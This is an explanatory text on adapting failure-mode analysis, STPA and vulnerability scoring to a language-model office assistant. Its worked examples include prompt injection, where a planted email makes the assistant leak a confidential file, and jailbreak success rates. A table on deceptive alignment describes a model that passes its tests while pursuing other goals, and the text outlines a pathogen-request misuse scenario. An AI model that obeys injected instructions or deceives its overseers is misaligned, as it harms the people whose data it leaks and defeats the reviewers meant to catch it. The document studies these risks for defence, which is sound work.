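The misdirected file may involve no fault in the model. A developer can fix the cause by making the lookup stop and ask which person is meant whenever two people match. The injected instruction is harder to fix because no current model reliably resists such instructions. The analyst should still list resisting them as a function, so that the row shows that the company depends on the limits around the tools.

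The effect of one failure is often the cause of another, so worksheet rows also connect. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, fill in a worksheet for a model that helps physicians read scans. "Faulty ML output" is an effect at the model's step and a cause at the physician's step. They rate the three causes of a faulty output 1, 2 and 3 for occurrence but the faulty output itself 6, which is hard to reconcile. The numbers are only illustrative, but a real team could make the same mistake, and can catch it by checking whether each effect is about as frequent as its causes combined.

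### What the adaptations change

Researchers proposed FMEA for machine learning before chatbots became common. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2020 internal audit framework by Raji and co-authors among the works that discuss FMEA's benefits. Later adaptations differ mainly in what they treat as a part of the system.

STRIDE-AI (2022) treats assets, such as a training set or a deployed model, as the parts to analyze. Its FMEA has four steps. The first lists the functions, and the third looks for defects to match to threats. In the second, which adds the most to an ordinary worksheet, the people who manage the work specify what each function needs from other assets, which links the functions into a network. For the office assistant, they would record that a correct delivery date depends on the retrieval index holding the current order.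 The method also uses the severity of a failure as the minimum severity of the matching threat. This makes sense because an attacker who can trigger a failure can usually time it to do more harm than it would at a random moment.

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) presents the vehicle industry's open-source version, developed mostly by staff at the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics. It analyses the making of a model as a process, much as a car maker would analyse an assembly line, and divides it into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. The template, available on GitHub, already lists failure modes, causes and good practices for each step, and the team using it adds the ratings. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help analysts find causes. At the step that prepares data for training,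 "missing" directs analysts to badly handled gaps in the data, for which the template recommends a standard cleaning procedure.

A company that rents its model can't inspect most of these steps, because the provider carries them out. But the rows about data also apply to the retrieval index, which the company fills itself. One row lists outdated information as an effect of late data collection, and an index full of last year's price lists has this fault. The template also recommends having a way to return to an earlier release, but the company can do this only while the provider keeps the old model running.

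Schmitt and colleagues left a demonstration of the method to future work. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) describes uses in autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and calls the method proven, though this is the judgement of the method's own developers. It also adds two steps. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyses hazards to the whole system. In the other, the team constructs the correct answers or rewards used in training. This step matters for language models too, because their developers also train them with rewards.

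In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) add the user groups affected by each failure to the worksheet and include fairness in the ratings of likelihood and severity. They define fairness as satisfying people's claims in proportion, so people with equal claims should be treated equally well. Suppose the office assistant gives wrong dates to 0.5% of suppliers who write in English and 4% of those who write in Polish. If one supplier in ten writes in Polish, the overall rate is 0.85%, and a single row would hide that the error rate is eight times higher for Polish. Using a separate row for each language shows the difference and may also help identify the cause.

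Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA covers models, agents and groups of agents. It lists twelve failure modes at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its progress, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents together with their governance. For each failure mode, it gives typical causes, signals that engineers could use to detect it, and controls. For example, the signals for an invented policy are missing citations and contradictions with the sources, and the controls include checking where each claim came from.

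A list of signals is more useful to a development team than a detection rating, because engineers can build a monitor for a signal such as missing citations. But the AI-FMEA table has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so a team that needs an order of priority has to add them. The paper's case studies concern self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated perception errors, so its table for agents is still a proposal.

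### Parts without a specified function

An engineer can say what a pump's seal should do and measure how much it leaks. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's safety standard, argued that existing methods of failure analysis also apply to machine learning. Its reasoning was that machine learning may have new kinds of fault, for example in the training set, but most software failures take the form of an incorrect output for a given input.

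This argument holds for the wrong delivery date, because there is a record to compare it with. The argument is weaker for a request such as "write a tactful reply to this angry supplier". Two managers may disagree about whether the same email is tactful, so neither the tester nor the analyst can say when the assistant has failed.

Splitting the model itself into parts doesn't help. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions are spread through it with no clear boundaries. Other interviewees proposed dividing a system by its intended uses or by the steps of its development. Intended uses are the better choice for an application built on a rented model, because the company can control and test them. The worksheet above divides the model's work this way, with separate functions for summarising an order, answering a policy question and reading an outside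 email.

Pan and colleagues want the function to cover reasoning as well as answers. They count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and an admission that the evidence is incomplete as a success. If the assistant guesses the right date without opening the order, it passes the test in the first row but will probably fail on another order. Its explanation may not reveal the guess because, as they note, a model can produce a fluent justification after the fact. A tester should therefore check the log to see whether the assistant opened the order.

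Even with careful wording, the worksheet covers only the tasks that somebody thought of. Employees can type anything into the office assistant, and some will use it to translate contracts or check invoices. The interviewees had the same worry about models with no defined application or many different ones. A company can reduce the problem by reading a sample of real requests every month and adding a row for each new use, or by blocking uses that nobody has analysed.

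### Estimating a failure rate from test runs

The occurrence column assumes that a failure has a fairly stable rate. Mercolli and colleagues take their scale from a radiotherapy report by a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The scale runs from "failure unlikely" (below 0.01%) to "failures inevitable" (above 5%). They note that analysts usually have to rely on judgement because reliable data is scarce.

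A language-model application is easier to test than a radiotherapy machine, so the team can run it and count. Suppose it asks the assistant for 300 delivery dates and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

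(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. At 100,000 emails a day, that would mean 1,000 wrong dates a day. The team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support the lowest rating on the medical scale.

A few observed failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Three wrong dates in 300 runs suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%. The worksheet should show the number of runs beside the rating so that readers can tell a measurement from a guess.

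The calculation also requires the test runs to resemble real use. Running three emails a hundred times each gives 300 runs, but they mostly measure how the assistant handles those three emails. Repeats do show how consistent the assistant is, and Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often *all* repeats of a task succeed. An assistant that succeeds on a task 95% of the time would succeed ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

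Failures in the field can cluster, which makes a count look more precise than it is. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests in California. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly under the usual assumption that events are independent, but they could not distinguish the trend from zero after allowing for clustering. Wrong dates could also cluster if one bad file in the index spoils every answer about a particular supplier.

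A measured failure rate also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues advise that when a team changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, it should retest whatever the change may have affected. If the provider replaces the model behind the office assistant in March, the 300 clean runs from February were tests of the old model. The team can rerun the same 300 questions after each change, but it will also need new ones, in case developers have tuned the prompt to the old ones.

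None of this gives a rate for the injected instruction, because an attacker chooses the inputs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing filter. An attacker whose first hundred attempts fail will use what they learned to design the next one, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk of a breach.

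Assuming that attempts are independent can also overestimate how often an attack succeeds. Anthropic measured a success rate of 4.7% for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and 63% for a hundred attempts, but a hundred independent attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Attacks probably succeeded quickly on some test cases and almost never on others. The average success rate across test cases is therefore a poor guide to the weakest case, which is the one an attacker would look for.

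For the injected instruction, an honest analyst would record in the occurrence column who can email the assistant, how many attempts they can make unnoticed, how often a skilled tester succeeded within that many attempts, and the date of the test.

### Failures that combine

An analyst who studies failures one at a time, as the 1980 standard usually requires, can miss the kind of accident that Pan and colleagues describe. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is incorrect, although no single component appears to have failed.

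The office assistant could produce a wrong delivery date in the same way. The search returns the passage that best matches the question, but the passage comes from an old order that should not have been in the index. The model summarises it accurately, and the employee forwards the summary as company procedure allows. All three work as intended, and a worksheet with rows only for them has no place to record the error in the index.

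The function network in STRIDE-AI (2022) helps analysts notice missing jobs. Once an analyst writes that the summary needs an index of current orders, it is obvious that somebody has to remove old orders from the index. But the network can't show a dependency that nobody knows about. Checking every combination of failure modes also soon becomes impractical, since twenty failure modes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

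Mercolli and colleagues add a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An "or" gate means any one of several events is enough, while an "and" gate means they must all happen. In their example, a patient gets a wrong prescription because of the model only if the model's output is wrong *and* the physicians fail to notice. The tree complements the worksheet because it starts from the few outcomes that matter most and leaves out combinations of events that wouldn't cause them.

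Groups of agents add failure modes in the connections between agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents in some hierarchies violated their authorization more often as tasks passed through more agents, even while they completed more tasks. They recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorization rather than a summary that one agent passed to another.

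### Checks that fail together with what they check

The physicians' review in Mercolli and colleagues' fault tree is a good safeguard only if the physicians notice the model's errors. Suppose the office assistant gets 1% of dates wrong and the employee misses 10% of wrong dates in general. If the two are independent, 0.1% of messages go out with a wrong date. But the model's wrong dates tend to be plausible ones from the same email thread, and an employee who has seen a hundred correct summaries may have stopped opening the order. If the employee misses 60% of the model's wrong dates, 0.6% of messages go out with a wrong date, six times as many.

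A second model used as the checker can have the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, and warn against multiplying their separate failure rates. A second copy of the model, given the same thread with two dates, may well choose the same wrong date. A few lines of code that compare the date with the order database would be a better check, because they don't depend on the model's reading of the thread.

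A team can measure detection by planting errors, for example by putting 50 wrong dates into summaries and counting how many the employees catch. If they miss five, the miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. On Mercolli and colleagues' scale, the worst rating applies to failures that go unnoticed more than 20% of the time, so the team couldn't rule out that rating from this result. To support the best rating, a miss rate below one in 10,000, the team would need to plant about 30,000 errors and the employees would need to catch them all.

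Planted errors are informative only if they resemble the real ones. Touzet and colleagues provide an extreme case in their example of an FMEA for advanced AI:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | The system takes harmful, unprompted actions to achieve its goals |
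| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but not zero |
| Detection | Extremely low |

Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but pursues other goals when it can. In this row, human review is both the check and part of the cause, because the training rewarded whatever got past the reviewers. A deceptive model would be expected to pass its tests, so a clean result is weak evidence, and no number of ordinary test runs can produce a trustworthy detection rating. Touzet and colleagues conclude that the row justifies more investment in estimating and reducing the risk. That is reasonable, but the worksheet doesn't show how much more investment is justified.

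The detection entry is also easy to copy wrongly. "Extremely low" describes the chance of noticing the failure, so it scores 10 on the usual scale. In their 2022 paper, Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would give this failure a 1. Their later study describes the scale in the correct direction. A team should write the meaning of 1 and 10 at the top of the column.

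### What practitioners made of FMEA

For the 2022 paper, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and then discussed it for about ten. None of the practitioners was an expert in safety engineering, so the interviews record newcomers' impressions of the methods and don't test how well the methods work.

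The practitioners liked the ordered steps of FMEA, and some already used something similar. They could name failure modes easily but doubted they could name them all. Several asked whether the effect column should cover harm to the company, the users or society. Likelihood was also hard to estimate. One research scientist explained that a future risk might be 10% or 90% likely and nobody could tell which. The practitioners also noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people and the system interact.

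The office assistant's wrong date harms the supplier before it harms the company, and its misdirected file harms the people named in it. A separate effect column for each group in the worksheet keeps the team from quietly leaving anyone out.

Many practitioners expected their companies' culture to be the main obstacle. A product manager said either method would require new kinds of staff and different incentives, because product teams gain from launching. STPA seemed to need even more preparation, and some practitioners wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it.

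### System-theoretic process analysis

Analysts use STPA to find unsafe interactions, including those in which every part works as intended. They first list the losses people care about and the system states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part, through which actions and with what feedback. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, or take it at the wrong time, and work out how that could happen.

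Suppose the loss is a breach of confidentiality and the dangerous state is the assistant sending a file to somebody who shouldn't have it. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | When it is unsafe | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Approves a message | The recipient is the wrong Anna | The approval screen shows only first names |
| Application code | Sends an approved message | The attachment changed after the approval | The code records that the employee approved, but not which version |
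| IT department | Removes a file from the index | It acts after the assistant has used the file | The payroll office reports restricted files once a month |
| Manager | Sets a target for replies per hour | The target leaves no time to check recipients | Reports to the manager show speed but not mistakes |

The FMEA row for the misdirected file listed the employee's approval as an existing check. In STPA, the approval is an action that can itself be unsafe, and the analyst examines what information the employee has when clicking the button. The analysis also includes the manager, who would never appear on a list of the software's parts.

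Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a large language model. In their scenario, a malicious user disguises a request for a laboratory protocol, an automated policy check authorises it, and the human who could override the check acts too late to stop the user getting instructions for making a new pathogen. An FMEA could list the mistaken authorisation and the slow response in separate rows. STPA puts them in one scenario, which makes it easier to see that the human must be able to override the check before the model answers.

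The text-to-image study is rare in that the same team used both methods on one system. Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models. They then examined how developers prepare training data and combine the model with filters in a product, and how artists use that product. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

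For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 of the failure modes had clear social or ethical implications. Using both methods, they found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, so the model would serve artists from those groups badly. With STPA, they also found ways that coordination between teams could fail, such as the staff responsible for ethical requirements delivering them too late for the product team to build the filters.

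For the combined product, FMEA gave 14 failure modes and STPA gave 16 unsafe control actions. These similar totals are weak evidence about coverage, because neither list was meant to be complete and nobody had an independent list of the problems to compare them with. The same person also led both analyses, so an idea from one could have carried over to the other. The late requirements are better evidence for STPA, since the FMEA divided the same process into filtering steps and so had no row for a conversation between teams. An FMEA that included "deliver the requirements before filtering begins" as a function could also have found the problem.

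FMEA is still better when a part has a clear function and a measurable failure rate. STPA doesn't estimate how likely an unsafe action is, so the company can't use it to find out whether wrong dates or misdirected files are more frequent. The team can also easily turn an FMEA row into a test to rerun after every update, by checking the listed function and counting how often the failure mode occurs. More engineers know how to read an FMEA worksheet, which matters when a safety assessor or a new colleague has to review it.

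Drawing the control structure before filling in the worksheet gives some of the benefit of both. *The ML FMEA in Action* moves toward this with its "Step Zero". For the office assistant, the drawing would add a row to the worksheet for the approval screen. The screen's function is to show the recipient's full name, address and employer, which a tester can check in a minute.

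## Scoring and ranking what the analysis finds

By this stage the company has a diagram of the office assistant, a list of threats and an FMEA worksheet, but it can't deal with every row at once. The usual solution is to score each row and start with the highest. Engineers have devised several scoring methods, and different methods can rank the same rows in opposite orders.

### Why the product of three ratings misleads

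Suppose the analyst rates two failures. In one, an instruction planted in an email makes the assistant send a confidential file to an outsider. In the other, a summary gives the wrong delivery date.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected email leaks a confidential file | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Summary gives the wrong date | 4 | 7 | 4 | 112 |

The dates have a higher RPN than the leak, so the company would fix them first. That order may be right, since a frequent small harm can add up to more than a rare large one. But the RPN isn't evidence either way, because it is calculated from ordinal ratings, which only put things in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. Wheeler (2011) explains in a Quality Digest column that even adding such ratings is meaningless unless the steps between them are equal.

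A team could relabel the worst severity level from 10 to 12 without changing the order of the levels. The leak would then score 12 × 2 × 5 = 120 and rank first, even though neither failure has changed. The original ranking therefore depended partly on the choice of labels.

The scores are also unevenly spread. John Bowles pointed out in 2003 that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. The highest is 1,000, the next is 900 and the one after that is 810. Twelve combinations give 100, including those for the leak and for a failure with a severity of 1 that happens constantly and that no test would catch.

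*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that equally small changes in the ratings can change the RPN by very different amounts. If the analyst raises the leak's occurrence from 2 to 3, its RPN rises by 50 and it moves to the top. Raising the occurrence of the wrong date by one point adds only 16. The leak's position therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how often an attack will happen, which is the rating the analyst has the least evidence for.

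### Action Priority

The car industry has an alternative to the RPN. VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018) explains that suppliers to both American and German car makers had to rate the same failures on two sets of scales, one from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the other from the German industry association, VDA. In 2019, the two bodies published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with Action Priority. The analyst looks up the three ratings in a table and reads off a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection.

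Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condenses the handbook's table into a small matrix. These are its entries for the severities of the two failures:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
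| 9–10 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 4–6 | 8–10 | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 4–6 | 6–7 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4–6 | 4–5 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 4–6 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For a High row, the team must either improve the controls or write down why the current ones are adequate. It should do the same for a Medium row, and it may leave a Low row alone. AIAG (2020) clarifies in its corrections to the handbook that a team can't lower a row's priority without taking action.

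A lookup table avoids the arithmetic problem because it doesn't multiply the ratings. It also separates some failures that share an RPN. In Barsalou's example, two failures each have an RPN of 120. The one with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 2 gets High, while the one with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 10 gets Low.

The table rates both the leak and the wrong date Medium, so it doesn't separate them. The draft that VDA QMC presented recommends that managers review any row with a severity of 9 or 10 and a High or Medium priority, so they would still see the leak. VDA QMC also stresses that the three levels rank the need for action, not the size of the risk.

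To estimate how much work the new method saves, Barsalou generated 10,000 random rows in which every rating was equally common. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, and 3,199 were High under the new method. He used the RPN threshold only for this comparison because he thinks real FMEAs shouldn't have one. A team that acted only on High rows would have 38% fewer rows to address than one that used the threshold, but the saving disappears if it also acts on Medium rows. The methods also select different rows, since 249 High rows had an RPN below 100 and 625 Low rows had one of at least 100. Real worksheets don't contain every rating equally often, so these numbers don't show what a typical team would save.

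On the office assistant, a team that acted only on High rows would fix neither failure. That conclusion depends on giving the leak an occurrence rating of 2, which the 2018 draft would probably not allow. The draft gives a 10 to failures whose frequency nobody can determine yet, and mentions new technology whose conditions of use vary too widely to predict. A 10 would make the leak High and raise its RPN to 500. This is a reasonable way to handle unknown frequencies, but a company with a new assistant could end up with a 10 in most rows.

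The draft also has a supplement for failures that occur while the customer is using the product, which suits the assistant better than the scales for factory tests. It replaces the detection rating with a monitoring rating, based on whether the system or the driver notices the fault *in time to respond*. A log that reveals the leaked file the next morning might get a 5 for detection, but it would get a 10 for monitoring because nobody can unsend the email.

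### DREAD and risk matrices

DREAD is a scoring method that Microsoft developed for security threats. The analyst rates five factors from 1 to 10 and takes the average:

- Damage: how much harm the attack could do.
- Reproducibility: how easily an attacker can repeat it.
- Exploitability: how easy it is to carry out.
- Affected users: how many people it would harm.
- Discoverability: how easily someone could find the weakness.

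Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, report that people now use DREAD less, in favor of more structured methods, because different assessors score the same threat differently. They had the same problem when they used language models as assessors. GPT-4o rated one attack 8 for discoverability because it interpreted the word as how well known the attack was among researchers. After they explained the definition, it changed the rating to 5.

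Reproducibility is especially ambiguous for language models. If a planted instruction works one time in twenty, one analyst may score its reproducibility as 2 because it usually fails, while another may score it as 9 because the attacker can send twenty emails.

Averaging also lets easy, harmless attacks outrank damaging ones. Suppose a supplier can make the assistant write all its replies in rhyme. With ratings of 2 for damage, 3 for affected users and 9 for the other three factors, this attack scores 6.4. The leaked file might get 10 for damage, 3 for reproducibility, 6 for exploitability, 3 for affected users and 5 for discoverability, for a score of 5.4.

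A risk matrix sorts likelihood and impact into bands, and a grid gives the result for each combination. OWASP's Risk Rating, a method for web applications, treats ratings below 3 as low, from 3 to just under 6 as medium, and 6 or above as high.

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
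| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

Small differences matter too much near the edge of a band. In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's results, two jailbreaks have the same score of 2.8, but one is rated Medium and the other High. Their likelihood ratings average 5.6 and 6.0, which fall on either side of the boundary between bands.

Differences within a band don't affect the rating, however large they are. Suppose a company sets its band limits at a 30% and 60% chance per year, and at losses of €30,000 and €60,000. A failure with a 59% chance of costing €59,000 has an expected cost of about €35,000 and is rated Medium. A failure with a 61% chance of costing €31,000 has an expected cost of about €19,000 and is rated High. Louis Anthony Cox criticised risk matrices for such reversals in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the severe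 risks are mostly rare and the frequent ones mostly mild, as with the leak and the wrong date.

### Microsoft's case for putting impact first

Microsoft rejects scoring threats by multiplying impact by likelihood for AI systems that run at a very large scale, because it thinks this makes severe but unlikely risks look acceptable. It recommends that teams plan a response to every threat, however unlikely, using impact to decide which threats to address first and likelihood to choose the type of response. Teams may handle rare but severe failures by escalating them to a person, but frequent failures need automated controls.

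The Department of Defense's 1980 standard already allowed ranking by severity alone. Microsoft's AI bug bar also assigns severity without regard to how likely an attack is. Microsoft adds an argument about scale. If a failure occurs once in a million interactions, a system that handles ten million interactions a day will have ten such failures a day.

This arithmetic is correct, but it uses the chance of failure per interaction when the company cares about the number of failures per day. Multiplication still works with the daily count, since the harm of one failure times ten failures a day is a sensible estimate of the daily harm. Occurrence scales can hide the number of failures per day. On the medical scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, the lowest rating covers every rate below one in 10,000. At ten million interactions a day, that rating could mean ten failures or nearly a thousand.

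The argument from scale is also weaker for a small company. If its assistant handles 2,000 emails a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once every 500 days. The company may still be right to put impact first, because it can't estimate how often an attacker will succeed, and one leaked payroll may be more than it can tolerate.

When a company has measured quantities, it should multiply them. If 1% of 100,000 daily emails contain a wrong date and each costs €5 to correct, the errors cost €5,000 a day. Ranking by the severity of a single wrong date would hide that cost. Under Microsoft's rule, the dates still get an automated control, but the rule doesn't specify when many small losses should rank above a rare large one.

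The rule also doesn't determine which threats to address first when many share the top impact. A planted email, a stolen employee login and a tampered system prompt could all leak the payroll outside the company, so each gets a 10. Ranking them by likelihood would bring back the estimates that the rule was meant to avoid. It is more practical to look for the control that would stop the most threats. The rule on permitted readers in FIDES, for example, would block the leak in all three cases, provided the attacker can't also change the list of readers.

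Microsoft's advice on responses also needs care. A planted instruction may look rare only because nobody has tried it yet, and an attacker who finds one that works can send it to a thousand companies. Manual review after the event would be too late to stop a file from leaking.

### Four scoring systems and 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether existing scores can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 published attacks, eight for each of seven types:

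- jailbreaks that use the model's internals ("white-box");
- jailbreaks that need only its answers ("black-box");
- prompt injection;
- evasion, in which small changes to a text mislead the model;
- model extraction, which here mostly means getting training data out;
- membership inference;
- poisoning and backdoors.

One study scored every attack with DREAD, OWASP's Risk Rating and two systems that use fixed choices instead of ratings out of 10. The first of these two, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), is the standard way to score software flaws. The analyst makes eight choices, such as whether the attacker needs an account, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. The second, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree to reach one of four instructions: defer, schedule, act out of cycle or act immediately.

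The researchers then measured how much each factor varied within each type of attack. For ratings out of 10, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The eight white-box jailbreaks, for example, scored 9, 6, 7, 6, 9, 8, 6 and 9 for reproducibility. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation 1.32, so the coefficient is 17.6%. For fixed choices they used entropy:

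*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of attacks that received each value. If all get the same value, the entropy is zero and the factor can't distinguish between the attacks.

| System | A factor that barely varied | The factors that varied most |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage, mostly between 7 and 9 | Reproducibility: 17.6% for white-box jailbreaks, 21.1% for prompt injection |
| CVSS | Attack vector, "network" for 55 of 56 attacks | Attack complexity |
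| OWASP Risk Rating | Size of the group of attackers, under 9.2% in six of the seven types | Confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| SSVC | Exploitation, "proof of concept" for 53 of 56 attacks | Technical and public-safety impact, but only slightly |

For the CVSS attack vector, the entropy across all 56 attacks works out at about 0.13 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits for a factor with four values. In DREAD, damage varied by less than 10% in five of the seven attack types, by 13.5% for evasion and by 10.9% for membership inference. Discoverability, exploitability and affected users each varied by about 10%. The CVSS impact factors differed between types, since extraction damages confidentiality and poisoning damages integrity, but they hardly varied within a type. OWASP's ratings varied somewhat more than the CVSS choices because they run from 1 to 10.

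Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models. They suggest that new ones should include success rates, the kind of model under attack, and harms such as misinformation and loss of trust.

Their results support a narrower conclusion, because low variation in the scores is a fault only if the attacks differ in how dangerous they are, which the study doesn't measure independently. Eight jailbreaks that all bypass the same safety training may deserve similar scores. High variation wouldn't be evidence of accuracy either, since random scores would also vary a great deal.

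The low variation may also come from the raters. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored the attacks, and the researchers averaged and rounded the results. Averaging tends to pull scores toward the middle. In one case the models gave an attack 6, 5 and 8 for damage, and the published rating is 6. The researchers also reviewed the reasoning behind each score and questioned the models when the reasoning seemed mistaken. This caught real errors but also affected what they were measuring. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, the researchers asked for distinct ones, and it changed three ratings by one point each.

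To check the method, they had the models score nine older vulnerabilities with official scores, and judged that the results matched closely. The models agreed with the official choices on every factor in seven of the nine cases for CVSS, but in only one for SSVC. The CVSS result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the official scores had been public for years and the models may have learned them in training.

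The scores for the 56 attacks contain similar disagreements. For PAIR, a black-box jailbreak, the CVSS entry records a high impact on integrity and a low one on confidentiality, while the OWASP entry gives integrity a 1 and confidentiality an 8. Four of the sixteen CVSS scores for jailbreaks don't follow from the choices printed beside them. For example, four attacks have the same eight choices, but three score 7.5 and the fourth scores 7.1. The entropy results don't depend on these totals, but a team that used the totals to rank attacks would get the wrong order.

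SSVC has the same difficulty with ties as Microsoft's rule. Of the 24 white-box jailbreaks, membership inference attacks and poisoning attacks, it rated 19 "immediate". A team that can act on only five of those 19 this month would need another way to choose.

### One email, three CVSS scores

The 56 attacks came from research papers rather than particular products, which may explain part of the low variation. Much of what CVSS measures depends on the system under attack. Moia and colleagues therefore record a severity level for each threat and the scenarios to which it applies. The design choices they consider include which resources the model can access and where its prompts come from.

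The effect of such choices is easy to calculate. When an attack stays within one system, version 3.1 of CVSS uses these formulas:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four letters stand for the attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. The score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

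Suppose the supplier sends the same planted instruction to three versions of the office assistant. In each case the attack comes over the network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77) and needs no account (0.85). User interaction scores 0.62 if an employee has to do something first and 0.85 if not.

| Version of the assistant | Confidentiality | Integrity | Employee must act first | Impact + exploitability | Score |
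|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only shows summaries to the employee | None | Low | Yes | 1.41 + 2.84 | 4.3 |
| Searches files and sends mail on request | High | Low | Yes | 4.22 + 2.84 | 7.1 |
| Searches files and answers every email by itself | High | Low | No | 4.22 + 3.89 | 8.2 |

The email is identical in all three cases, so a single CVSS score for "prompt injection" would give the company very little information. Comparing the cases suggests useful design changes, since removing file access and the ability to send lowers the score by 2.8, and requiring the employee to start each task lowers it by 1.1.

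The CVSS score also depends on whether an attack reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw. If an analyst treated the assistant and the file store as separate components, the third score would rise from 8.2 to 9.3, which CVSS classifies as Critical. Experts also disagree about real cases such as EchoLeak, which received two different scores.

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that starts from CVSS and adds factors for agents, such as how autonomously they act, which tools they use and whether they have memory. This should help a company compare agents. It will probably help less with ranking threats to a single agent, because most of these factors describe the agent and would be the same for every threat to it.

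### The four worksheet rows in order

The worksheet below for the office assistant has four rows with illustrative ratings. The invented rule gets a 10 for detection because nothing checks for it. The matrix is OWASP's, with severity used as the impact and occurrence as the likelihood.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Rank by RPN | Rank by severity | Matrix | Action Priority |
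|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a policy rule | 6 | 5 | 10 | 300 | 1 | 3 | High | Medium |
| Sends a file to the wrong Anna | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 | 2 | 2 | High | Medium |
| Gives the wrong delivery date | 4 | 7 | 4 | 112 | 3 | 4 | High | Medium |
| Leaks a file after a planted instruction | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | 4 | 1 | Medium | Medium |

The invented rule has the highest RPN mainly because of the missing check. If the developers made the code reject any rule without a matching passage in the policy documents, the detection rating might fall to 3 and the RPN to 90, which would move the row from first to last. The RPN is therefore useful for finding rows where a new check would help, even though it is a poor measure of risk.

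The matrix ignores detection, so the missing check makes no difference. Three failures with severities of 4, 6 and 8 fall in the same High band, and the leak comes last because its low likelihood offsets its high impact. Action Priority does not rank the failures here.

Only the ranking by severity puts the leak first. This ranking is also a legitimate use of the ratings, since sorting requires only that a higher number means a worse outcome. If the analyst changes the leak's occurrence from 2 to 10 because nobody knows the true rate, its RPN rises to 500, the matrix rates it Critical, and its Action Priority is High. The leak moves from last place to first under the RPN and the matrix, but its rank by severity stays the same.

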